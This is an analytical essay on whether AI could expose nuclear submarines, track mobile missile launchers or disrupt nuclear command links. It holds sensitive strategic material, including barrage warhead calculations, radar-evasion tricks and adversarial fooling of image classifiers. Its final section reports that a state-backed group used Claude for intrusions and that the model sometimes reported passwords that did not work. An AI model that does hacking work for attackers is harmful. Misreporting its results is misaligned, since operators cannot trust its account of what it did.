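Since seawater blocks radar, radar satellites look for the faint pattern that a submarine's wake can leave on the surface. They work at night and through cloud, and both superpowers worked hard on the method from the 1970s. Chinese simulations match the published American finding that the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. AI is very good at finding patterns in images, but the sea surface is full of other wakes and currents that it can mistake for a submarine.

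Lidar uses laser pulses instead of radio waves. China's national marine laboratory in Qingdao has worked on a satellite lidar meant to find submarines as deep as 500 metres. If clear water removes 3% of the light with each metre, about 0.2% returns from a depth of 100 metres. From 500 metres, less than one part in ten trillion returns, even before counting losses from light that misses the submarine or the detector. Software can clean up a weak signal, but almost no light comes back from that depth. Cloud also blocks the laser, and it covers 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

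Seabed cables suit AI better because they provide power, a fast link to shore and years of recordings from one place, which help software learn the normal background noise there. But each cable covers only the water around it. Navies have long laid lines of hydrophones on the sea floor, and engineers can now use optical fibre itself as a sensor by measuring how sound slightly stretches it. China completed a shore-based fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and in 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

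Underwater drones could in principle follow submarines in relays. Stefanick calculates that if drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, it would take about 100,000 of them to cover 10 million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. A signal loud enough to carry that far might also alert the submarine. At an assumed $1 million each, the 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion. The tenfold fall in hardware costs that Pimpale expects from AI would reduce that to $10 billion, which several states could afford, but the signals might still alert the submarine.

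Drone endurance is becoming less of an obstacle. Stefanick cites a Chinese estimate that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel 2,780 kilometres. Horowitz reports that China is now testing drones about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. AI could let them navigate and make decisions without a crew, but they would have to be very quiet to follow a missile submarine unnoticed.

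Software can find weaker signals when it receives raw data from many sensors than when each sensor sends only a short report of possible detections. But sending raw data requires fast links, and radio travels poorly through seawater. AI can therefore combine sensors most effectively where cables already run to shore, usually near the operating country's own coast.

### Why the forecasts disagree

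Bradbury and colleagues made the most pessimistic forecast for submarines, judging the oceans "likely" or "very likely" to become transparent by the 2050s. They expected better hiding technology to lower the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

They held a two-day workshop in 2019 and built a model of how progress in fields such as batteries, computing, ocean modelling and underwater communication would affect detection. They gave each link in the model a probability, generally 90% for fields that had recently advanced fast and 75% for those that had advanced steadily. They adjusted the results with evidence from a sample of scientific papers.

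The method makes its assumptions easy to inspect, and some look wrong. One is that if submarines have the technology to avoid detection, there is a 75% chance that the oceans will not become transparent. But the report defines a transparent ocean as one in which a navy can detect submarines, so the figure should be close to 100%. The model also estimates whether a network could detect submarines, which is much easier than following every one of them through a crisis. In an earlier paper from the same research project, the naval analyst Norman Friedman concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

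David Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent much sooner. In an essay for City St George's, a London university, he argues that AI will let navies predict where submarines are going as well as react to detections. Asia Times reports that he thinks the change could come in the mid-2030s and compares it to radar's effect on detecting aircraft. That comparison makes submarines sound easier to find than they are, because radio waves travel easily through air and an aircraft has little to hide behind.

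Stefanick, by contrast, expects new technology to protect submarines more than it exposes them over the next 20 years and beyond. A state defending its own coastal waters can use cables, aircraft, mines and noisy active sonar, and gather training data continuously. A distant attacker lacks most of these options. A network large enough to watch the open ocean would also be easy to notice, and its target would have years to prepare jammers and decoys.

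In the most recent detailed assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, called the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline*, published in September 2026, likewise concludes that the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent", though it adds "for now".

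The physical arguments are more convincing than the ANU model's probabilities, at least for the next decade or two. They are a weaker guide to the 2050s, because nobody can list the physical limits of a sensor that does not exist yet. AI might also make such sensors arrive sooner. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of normal progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines makes its first deployment.

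They offer this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. Faster research would help submarine designers too, and it would not change how quickly sound and magnetic fields weaken with distance. But a submarine ordered today may still be in service after 2050, and its designers cannot upgrade a hull as quickly as rivals can upgrade software.

### What navies are building

China's most ambitious project is Transparent Ocean, a planned network of seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine their data. Horowitz says the project is still in research and prototyping. He thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely, but he does not rule out a breakthrough.

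The network's main targets are American attack submarines near Taiwan and in the South China Sea. China has the advantage there because the waters are close to home and it can fill them with sensors. The network would be much less effective against American ballistic missile submarines, which can patrol far away. A Chinese think tank cited by Asia Times counted one American ballistic missile submarine and at least 11 attack submarines operating in the South China Sea region in 2024.

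In 2025, Chinese researchers claimed that AI could leave a submarine with only a one-in-20 chance of escape, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. The researchers worked at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute and published in the journal Electronics Optics & Control, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. Their system combines data from many underwater sensors to estimate a submarine's position, even when it uses decoys.

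The 5% comes from a computer simulation. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, by Edward Black and Kaushal, notes that the simulation assumes several layers of connected active and passive sensors around the submarine. It would presumably also need detailed data on how the target sounds. The result supports the idea of using AI in a dense defensive network, mainly in chokepoints and waters China already controls. It does not show that China has such a network, and it is weak evidence that AI could find a submarine in the middle of the Pacific. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that psychological warfare may partly explain the claim.

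Britain is building something similar on a small scale. In November 2026 it announced £90 million for Atlantic Net, a system of underwater sensors, drones and AI analysis for tracking Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity will help run the system and that the government expects it to start operating in 2027. Atlantic Net is the first operational phase of Atlantic Bastion, a larger programme also meant to help protect Britain's own missile submarines.

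With a budget of £90 million, Atlantic Net appears to have a modest aim. It can give warships earlier warning in selected areas, but it cannot watch the whole ocean. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once seen everything in a small stretch of water about 25 miles off the coast by layering several sensors, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

### Why Russian and Chinese submarines face a different risk

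American missile submarines, which usually patrol without escorts, survive because they are very quiet and have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Stefanick's ten hunters, which needed 180 days in 3 million square kilometres, would need about five years in an area ten times as large. Such a search would be hopeless even with much better sonar, so the more realistic danger is that a Russian or Chinese submarine detects an American one near its home port.

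Britain's submarines have the same ocean to hide in, but usually only one is on patrol, so an adversary that followed it out of its Scottish base would have no others to find at sea.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in bastions, which are protected waters near home. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, while China is thought to use the South China and Yellow Seas and perhaps nearby waters. Their bases are close to American allies, and Chinese boats must pass through narrow straits to reach the open Pacific. An American submarine or seabed array may therefore be able to detect a boat soon after it leaves port, without searching the open ocean.

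China's Type 094 submarines can threaten the United States from home waters. Their JL-3 missile has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, according to Erickson (2026), which puts large parts of the continental United States within reach. RUSI notes that the missile could reach much of the American west coast from the Bohai Sea, off northern China.

It is uncertain how easily the United States could find Chinese submarines in these waters. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Type 094 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while Chinese sources rated it as similar to America's Los Angeles class. RUSI says that it is still noisier than British and American missile submarines, although the latest versions are quieter. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding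 them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol. Russia's newest missile submarines are probably even harder to follow, because they may be almost as quiet as American ones.

An American submarine searching for missile submarines in a Chinese bastion risks being found itself. If Chinese sensors would find it at three times the rate at which it would find its target, they have a 75% chance of finding it before it finds its target. China can improve those odds by adding sensors, or by sending its missile submarines past a line of sensors to expose any submarine following them. AI helps with all of this, and China would have better data on the local background noise than the United States.

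The attack submarines needed for the hunt are also scarce. The United States had 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick's search would use ten against China and another ten against Russia, and the navy would want the same boats in a war over Taiwan to sink an invasion fleet and protect its aircraft carriers.

Chinese naval officers still worry about detection. Horowitz reports that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. Chinese military writing also includes a call for equipment to destroy and disrupt American surveillance nodes in space, at sea and underwater, according to an article by Ryan Martinson highlighted in Erickson (2025). This shows that some officers would rather attack the sensors than rely only on quieter submarines, though it is far from a plan to bomb an AI laboratory in peacetime.

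AI could make it harder for Chinese planners to settle their fear that their submarines can be found. The only improvement Sanchez considers real is in software, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a rival might not notice that kind of gain. China would therefore have to guess how large it was. In Stefanick's search of a bastion, a 6 dB gain would cut the search time from 180 days to 90. A Chinese planner who feared a 20 dB gain would expect the same search to take 18 days.

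## Can AI keep track of mobile missile launchers?

A mobile launcher should be much easier to find than a submarine, because light and radar pass easily through air. China's DF-31 launcher, for example, is about 18 metres long and drives on ordinary roads. But a crew can park a launcher under a roof, and on the road it is one large truck among many.

Most launchers spend peacetime in garrisons whose locations rival states generally know. In a crisis, crews drive them out to scattered hiding places, often under netting that distorts their outline and heat. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) collected Chinese press reports of exercises. In one exercise, crews on patrol fitted the warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. In another, a crew took 27 minutes to prepare and fire a missile. A launcher might therefore need to stand in the open for only half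 an hour in a week.

Some launchers will be out of sight whenever an attacker decides to strike, so the attacker must already have followed them to their hiding places. According to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned research plan with tentative findings, that requires watching the whole force for days or even weeks, in all weather.

Crews can predict when satellites will pass overhead and move only in the gaps between passes. Over three 20-minute gaps, a launcher driving at 50 km/h could travel 50 kilometres without appearing in any image, leaving the attacker 7,850 square kilometres to search. The plan's author thinks Lieber and Press, who are more pessimistic about mobile missiles, played down such gaps.

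An empty road also helps locate a launcher. If a launcher was in a valley and radar monitoring the only road out has recorded no traffic since, the launcher is still there. Software can map the probable locations of hundreds of launchers and update the map with every image, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

### What the sensors can cover

Camera satellites have become much cheaper and more numerous. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes 21 commercial SkySat satellites that photograph a given place about six times a day at half-metre resolution. More than 150 shoebox-sized Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth daily, but at 4-metre resolution, so a DF-31 launcher would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

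Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran found that four American submarine and bomber bases were all clear and in daylight at the same time for less than 1% of 2021. AI can sharpen a poor image, but it cannot recover details that clouds blocked from the camera.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image that can show parked vehicles. SAR can cover a small area in fine detail or a large area coarsely. Moving-target radar picks out vehicles by the slight change their motion causes in the echo's frequency, but it loses a vehicle that stops. The satellite moves about 1,200 times as fast as a truck at 20 km/h, so the truck's share of the frequency change is tiny. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has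 detected cars moving at 8 km/h.

The main problem is coverage. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites that could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, the constellation could have observed fast-moving vehicles 40% to 67% of the time.

Aircraft and drones can carry similar radars much closer to their targets. But they cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and in a war they would face air defences.

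Several satellites can also locate a launcher if they all receive the same radio transmission from it. Crews can respond by transmitting in short bursts or using landlines. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce the false messages.

### What software adds

Analysts can search images much faster with AI. In a 2017 test, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, to look for Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres. Analysts using the software took 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours by eye, and were about as accurate. At those rates, searching all of China once would take about 6,400 hours by eye and 75 hours with the software.

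But those sites had distinctive layouts and stayed in one place. A launcher looks much more like other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which wrongly flagged just 0.01% of other vehicles could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. To produce only one false target per launcher, the software could wrongly flag no more than one vehicle in a million.

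Combining sensors could achieve this. If radar and radio evidence each wrongly flagged one vehicle in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one vehicle in 100 million. This is the best argument for the claim in The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, that radar, optical images and AI can together provide constant, almost real-time surveillance of the whole world. But the errors are often related. A tunnel blocks both cameras and radar, and a launcher that isn't transmitting provides no radio evidence.

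Deception is a harder problem for the software. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since that test in 2021, but a state can save its best camouflage for a war, so newer software may never have trained on it.

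A crew can also try to fool the software. Researchers have found small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it, and changes designed for one network often work on others. The country that owns the launchers could therefore practise on its own software without access to the attacker's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such tricks, but they did not find a single trick that works against every defence.

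The simplest deception, disguising the launcher as an ordinary vehicle, requires no knowledge of AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. It would have been indistinguishable, even in the best satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

Once the software has found a launcher, it has to recognise the same one in the next image. In the radar system Li studied, a satellite could watch one place for about 13 minutes before another had to take over, so following a launcher through six hours of driving would require about 28 handovers. If the software identified each launcher correctly at 99% of handovers, the chance of still tracking every one of 25 launchers at the end would be below 0.1%. At 99.9%, it would be about 50%. A modest improvement in software could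 therefore matter a great deal, though these figures assume independent errors and no second chance to find a lost launcher.

### From a sighting to a warhead

Suppose 30 minutes pass between the last sighting of a launcher and the arrival of a warhead. A launcher that can travel at 50 km/h may then be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys vehicles within 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 25 warheads for a barrage, an attack that covers every possible position.

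The number of warheads needed is (vt/r)², where v is the launcher's speed, t is the time unseen and r is the radius within which a warhead destroys it. Doubling the time unseen therefore quadruples the number. The circles the warheads destroy leave gaps unless they overlap, so Li counts only 2r² of ground per warhead, which raises the total from 25 to 39.

Assuming a 5-kilometre blast radius favours the attacker. Li uses 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so a 5-kilometre radius would require about 525 kilotons, more than the 455 kilotons of the largest American submarine warhead. Covering the same circle with 100-kiloton warheads would take 76 of them, even if their blast areas did not overlap.

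Roads and terrain can make launchers easier to track by limiting where they can go. A loaded DF-31 launcher weighs about 56 tonnes by Li's estimate, close to the legal limit for Chinese roads, so it may be unable to use many tracks and bridges. Software with good maps can work out which routes remain. The table keeps the 5-kilometre radius and ignores overlap.

| Situation | Where the launcher could be | Warheads needed |
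|---|---|---|
| Open country, 50 km/h, unseen for 30 minutes | 1,960 square kilometres | 25 |
| The same, unseen for 60 minutes | 7,850 square kilometres | 100 |
| The same, unseen for 14 minutes | 430 square kilometres | 5 or 6 |
| Hilly country, 20 km/h, unseen for 30 minutes | 310 square kilometres | 4 |
| Sparse road network, 50 km/h, unseen for 30 minutes | 110 kilometres of road | 11 |
| A single road, 50 km/h, unseen for 30 minutes | 50 kilometres of road | 5 |

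Li used an average road density for China of 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, and the sparse network has a third of that. At the full average, the circle would contain about 330 kilometres of road and require 33 warheads, only six fewer than the 39 for open country with overlap. Roads therefore help the attacker most where they are sparse. Tunnels can remove this advantage, because a launcher deep inside one may survive a blast that would destroy it in the open.

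An intercontinental missile also takes roughly 30 minutes to reach its target, and a launcher can move during that time. An attacker who watched the launcher continuously until firing could still need 25 warheads to be sure of hitting it, and better recognition would not reduce that number. Firing from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away cuts the flight to about 14 minutes.

Sending the missile the launcher's new position in flight would help more. But Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could block them or divert the warhead. American warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about 10 minutes into the flight. To exploit live tracking, the United States would therefore need either a very large barrage or new missiles.

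Li calculated that an American barrage against the DF-31 would need between 2 and 80 warheads per launcher, depending on the launcher's speed and the number of roads. He expected China to have about 20 launchers, so the barrage would need at most 1,600 warheads. American submarines then carried 1,632 warheads of one type. He concluded that driving around would not save the DF-31s if the United States knew where they were.

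A larger force changes that result. China now has 132 mobile launchers, not counting its DF-26s. At 40 km/h, Li's method gives 8 to 16 warheads per launcher, or roughly 1,060 to 2,110 in total. The United States has 1,770 warheads deployed for all purposes.

### How launchers can hide from radar

Li looked for simple ways to defeat the 21-satellite system that the United States was then planning. A row of three-storey buildings beside the road would block the radar whenever the satellite was less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also could not detect moving vehicles almost directly below it. Together, these limits would leave the system with less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees.

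Moving-target radar measures only motion toward or away from the satellite. A launcher driving at 20 km/h would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds whenever it moved almost at right angles to the radar beam. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might then follow the wrong truck.

A flat-sided metal cover could also deflect much of the radar signal away from the satellite, reducing the launcher's radar cross-section, or how large it appears on radar. Li assumed a cross-section of 10 square metres for an ordinary launcher, which would require 21 satellites. Cutting it to 2 square metres would raise the number needed to 50. At 0.2 square metres it would take 200 satellites, and at 0.01 square metres, the theoretical limit, 2,139.

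Some of these tricks work only if there are few satellites. If five satellites could observe the same road from different directions, the launcher would rarely be behind a building or moving at right angles to all of them. Li recognised this but considered the extra satellites too expensive.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined the contest in more detail. He designed several constellations of radar satellites and estimated how well they could detect launchers using Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many trials with randomly varied conditions. He used a second model to track the attacker's growing uncertainty about where each launcher was, and a third to place warheads side by side over the possible positions. He then simulated attacks on two forces based on real nuclear forces, one comparable to the attacker's and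 one weaker.

Tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Cheap or already available countermeasures could still defeat the system, and the Stanton Foundation's plan gives jammers and simple decoys as examples. MacDonald thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other researchers had underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews would operate them badly.

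### Have cheaper satellites made tracking affordable?

Launch was never the main expense of a radar satellite. The CBO estimated that each additional radar satellite would cost about $1 billion, while launching a two-tonne satellite at Shuttle-era prices would have cost about $100 million. Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and now costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. It could fall to $500 on Starship.

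The satellites have also become cheaper, though the savings are smaller once coverage is taken into account. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that such a satellite surveys about a hundredth as much area per orbit as one of the CBO's. Matching the coverage of one CBO satellite would therefore take about a hundred of them, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That would save at most half the cost of the larger satellite, or perhaps two-thirds after adjusting for inflation.

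The CBO's design would have needed 88 large satellites to take detailed images of a given area 75% of the time. Matching them would take around 8,800 small satellites, which would cost $44 billion to $88 billion, excluding launch and operation. That is well below MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion, though 75% coverage would still leave many gaps in which launchers could move. Small satellites would also image a place more often and from more directions. If AI made them ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the hardware would cost $4 billion to $9 billion, which would not be much of an obstacle for a great power.

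The United States has started to build satellites that track moving targets. In August 2025, the Space Force expected to launch its first satellites for tracking ground vehicles in 2028 and had requested $1 billion for the work in its 2026 budget, according to *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025). That sum would buy roughly one of the CBO's satellites or 100 to 200 of ICEYE's. A year later, the service activated a squadron for the mission, according to *Space Force Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron for Space-Based Target Tracking* (Edwards, 2026).

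Development of satellites that track aircraft has gone faster than expected. In 2025 Albon described them as probably several years away, because the technology was less mature. By September 2026 the Space Force was preparing the first launches, according to SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026). This is a reason to think ground tracking could arrive before or after the 2028 date.

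The American programme is meant to do some of the work of radar aircraft that the Air Force has retired, and its budget is far too small for the system whose cost MacDonald estimated. But the satellites could also detect nuclear launchers. Fetter and Sankaran expect constellations built for routine military work to make rivals worry about their nuclear forces. Russia or China could not easily rule out that the satellites were also meant to find their launchers, especially since the sorting software would be secret.

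China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, which Fetter and Sankaran link to an effort to improve its military surveillance and targeting. Ludi Tance-4, a radar satellite China launched in 2023, flies high enough to keep the same region in view, but its reported resolution is 20 metres, and a launcher is shorter than that. Because the United States has no road-mobile nuclear missiles, a better Chinese system would mainly threaten Indian and Russian ones.

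Fetter and Sankaran note that large constellations are hard to destroy because the owner can quickly launch replacements. A state determined to stop such a system by force would therefore have a reason to act before most of the satellites were in orbit.

### What wars have shown

The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers failed. In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud-type missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the air and flew roughly 1,500 strikes against the launchers and their supporting sites. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's post-war study, could not confirm any of them. On 42 occasions crews saw a missile being launched, but they managed to attack the launcher's position only eight times.

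Iraqi crews used convincing decoys and drove away quickly after firing. Modern software might have helped the coalition spot a fleeing truck in radar data or direct an aircraft to it sooner, but it would have helped less with launchers already under cover. The hunt destroyed few or no launchers, though it may have disrupted the crews, since Iraq fired less often for much of the war. Disruption would not be enough for a nuclear attacker, who would need to destroy the launchers.

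The same war shows that software can perform badly in unexpected conditions. Iraqi missiles broke apart as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile-defence system. Fetter and Sankaran report that engineers had to make 11 changes to the system's software before it worked against these missiles. An attacker would not have time to make such changes during a disarming strike.

Ukraine received its first American HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022. Russia watched the front with satellites and many drones and repeatedly claimed to have destroyed launchers, but the first visually confirmed loss came in March 2024. HIMARS is harder to catch than a nuclear missile launcher because it is smaller and faster. But it has to operate fairly close to the enemy, while a Russian or Chinese nuclear launcher can stay far inside its own country.

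Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Its aircraft and drones operated over Iran for most of the 12-day war, and the Israeli military estimated that it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Iran was still firing on the last morning. Destroying half the launchers is a major success in a conventional war, but the same rate against 100 nuclear launchers would leave 50.

### Why North Korea is more exposed than Russia or China

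North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, around one-eightieth of the area of China, and has few paved roads. Aircraft flying outside its borders can observe part of the country. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive quickly. If ten minutes passed between the last sighting and the explosion, a launcher driving at 50 km/h could travel about 8 kilometres, and three warheads would roughly cover the area it could have reached. The United States would have enough warheads to use three on every launcher it found.

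The US military has funded research on using AI to search satellite images for signs that North Korea is preparing to launch a missile. But North Korea has many tunnels, and its newer solid-fuel missiles need less preparation in the open than liquid-fuel ones. Fetter and Sankaran add that Russia or China might help North Korea fool American software.

Russia is at the other extreme, with 198 long-range mobile launchers and an enormous territory to hide them in. Barraging them with 25 warheads each would take 4,950 warheads, nearly three times the number the United States has deployed. If each launcher were confined to a single road, the total would fall to 990, but that would still leave far fewer warheads to use against Russia's silos and submarines.

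China's mobile launchers could hide among the many similar vehicles on its busy roads, but most stay in garrison in peacetime. Better surveillance could therefore make a surprise attack easier even if it couldn't track launchers on the road. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker that already believed war was imminent might strike before the launchers dispersed if it saw crews preparing to leave.

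Li worried that if China's leaders believed American claims, true or not, that satellites could follow their launchers everywhere, they might start keeping nuclear warheads on the missiles while the launchers were moving.

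## Can AI-assisted hacking stop a retaliatory order?

An attacker that could block the launch order would not need to find submarines or mobile launchers, because their crews would never receive the instruction to fire. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) argues that weaknesses in command systems undermine the assumption, common in writing on nuclear strategy, that a secure second strike is easy to obtain.

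### The chain from warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) works as a chain of six links.

| Link | What happens | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect incoming missiles | Leaders lose the chance to launch before the missiles land |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the warning is real | They dismiss a real attack or believe a false alarm |
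| Decision | The leader chooses whether and how to retaliate | Nobody with authority acts, or the leader acts on false information |
| Order | A command post sends a coded message | No valid order goes out |
| Receipt | Crews receive the message and check that it is genuine | Intact weapons stay unused |
| Launch | The crew fires and the missile flies to its target | The missile does not leave or misses |

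The first two links matter most to a state that relies on launch on warning. If hackers blinded its satellites, its leaders would learn of the attack only from the explosions, but they could still retaliate with any weapons that survived. A failure in sending or receiving the order is more serious because it could keep the state from launching any of its surviving weapons.

Those later links are also hard to protect by duplication. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) explains that a network with many small hubs and many paths between them can lose several and keep working. Nuclear command posts, however, are few and have few connections, and orders flow only one way. States accept this fragility because the same structure stops a rogue officer from ordering a launch. Schneider considers command posts the hardest part of the system to hack and the most dangerous to lose.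 Advanced states now have so many warning sensors that hacking one achieves little, although the centres that process their data are more tempting targets.

Accidents show that one fault can affect many weapons. In October 2010, launch officers at a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American silo force at the time, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force blamed faulty hardware and said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. In an earlier accident, someone loaded a nuclear war training tape into a live American warning system. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that if such failures can happen by mistake, it must be at least technically possible to cause them on purpose. But the operators recovered from both accidents, and an attacker would have to remain undetected until a chosen moment and cause the failure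 then.

### How states protect the order

A launch order can travel by landline, satellite and several kinds of radio, and an attacker would have to cut every route to stop it. But routes that share software or components may fail together. Schneider warns that a state with hidden access to a component inside many of its rival's weapons might risk a first strike, although getting that access would take years. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has also left the United States with fewer spare routes, according to *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019).

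States also try to isolate nuclear networks from other computers. This helps, but Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges even though their control network had no connection to the internet. Some nuclear equipment is old enough to give a remote intruder few ways in. The US Air Force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks in its system for sending launch orders until 2019. Gartzke and Lindsay nevertheless count ageing infrastructure among the system's weaknesses. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation effort that includes more than $77 billion to replace analogue command equipment with digital systems, according to *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023).

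If an attack destroys the command posts on the ground, officers can send launch orders from aircraft. In 2019 Acton considered these airborne posts the least vulnerable means of communication, although he warned that long-range hypersonic interceptors might one day threaten them. Satellite links may also become more resilient. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations in low orbit to replace the few high-altitude satellites that now carry warnings and orders.

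A leader can also authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital. The United States no longer does this. The practice protects against hackers, but a commander might mistake a local breakdown for an attack. To be safe from hacking, a state would also have to rely on officers who can order a launch without electronic communications, and these officers are numerous and fairly junior.

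Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to most public accounts, leaders switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory and it loses contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the firing order as they fly. The details are secret, including how much of the process is automatic today.

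Each British prime minister writes the same "letter of last resort" to the commanders of all four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander opens the letter only after a series of checks suggests that nobody is left in London to give orders. The crew can fire without a code from shore.

### Why cutting communications mainly buys time

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) distinguishes between a "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an enemy's command system and a "pause button" that would delay its use of nuclear weapons. He considers the kill switch fanciful, because a state with enough time could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to pass on the order. A pause would probably delay some forces longer than others, because nuclear states run several command systems and the same attack would not work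 equally well on each.

How long the pause must last depends on which weapons the attacker must destroy. Half an hour might be enough for silos, because warheads could reach them in that time. Mobile launchers already hidden in the field could take days to find, and the pause would have to last that long. Submarines might take months, as in Stefanick's search, and by then the defender would almost certainly have found another way to send the order.

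Cutting communications, even permanently, will not necessarily prevent retaliation. The British letters are meant for use when submarines lose contact with London, and losing contact with the high command is one of Perimeter's conditions for launch. China may be more vulnerable to a temporary outage, because its officers would probably need working communications to bring stored warheads to their missiles.

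A Cold War programme suggests how a state might use such a pause. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an American project called CANOPY WING, which included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send Soviet forces false commands. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have done this without also striking the Soviet nuclear force. Once an enemy restored its communications, it would expect an attack and repair the weakness, so the method would probably work only once.

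A pause therefore mainly helps an attacker that can already destroy most of the enemy's weapons. It gives the attacker more time to find the rest, and the surviving missiles are somewhat easier to intercept if they arrive in small groups instead of all at once.

Spying on a command network could help the attacker more than disabling it. Satellites leave gaps in their coverage, but an intruder in the right network might continuously see the reported position of every mobile launcher. The defender can simply stop recording where its launchers are. The United States already does this with its missile submarines, whose positions on patrol are known only to the people aboard. A defender that finds the intruder can also plant false positions in the network.

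### What AI changes

Hackers spend much of their effort looking for flaws in software, and AI is good at this. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used open-source programs for planted flaws. The systems found 54 and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a lot since then.

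AI can carry out intrusions as well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* cited a newer Anthropic report of governments and other groups trying to use advanced AI for cyber and military-related operations.

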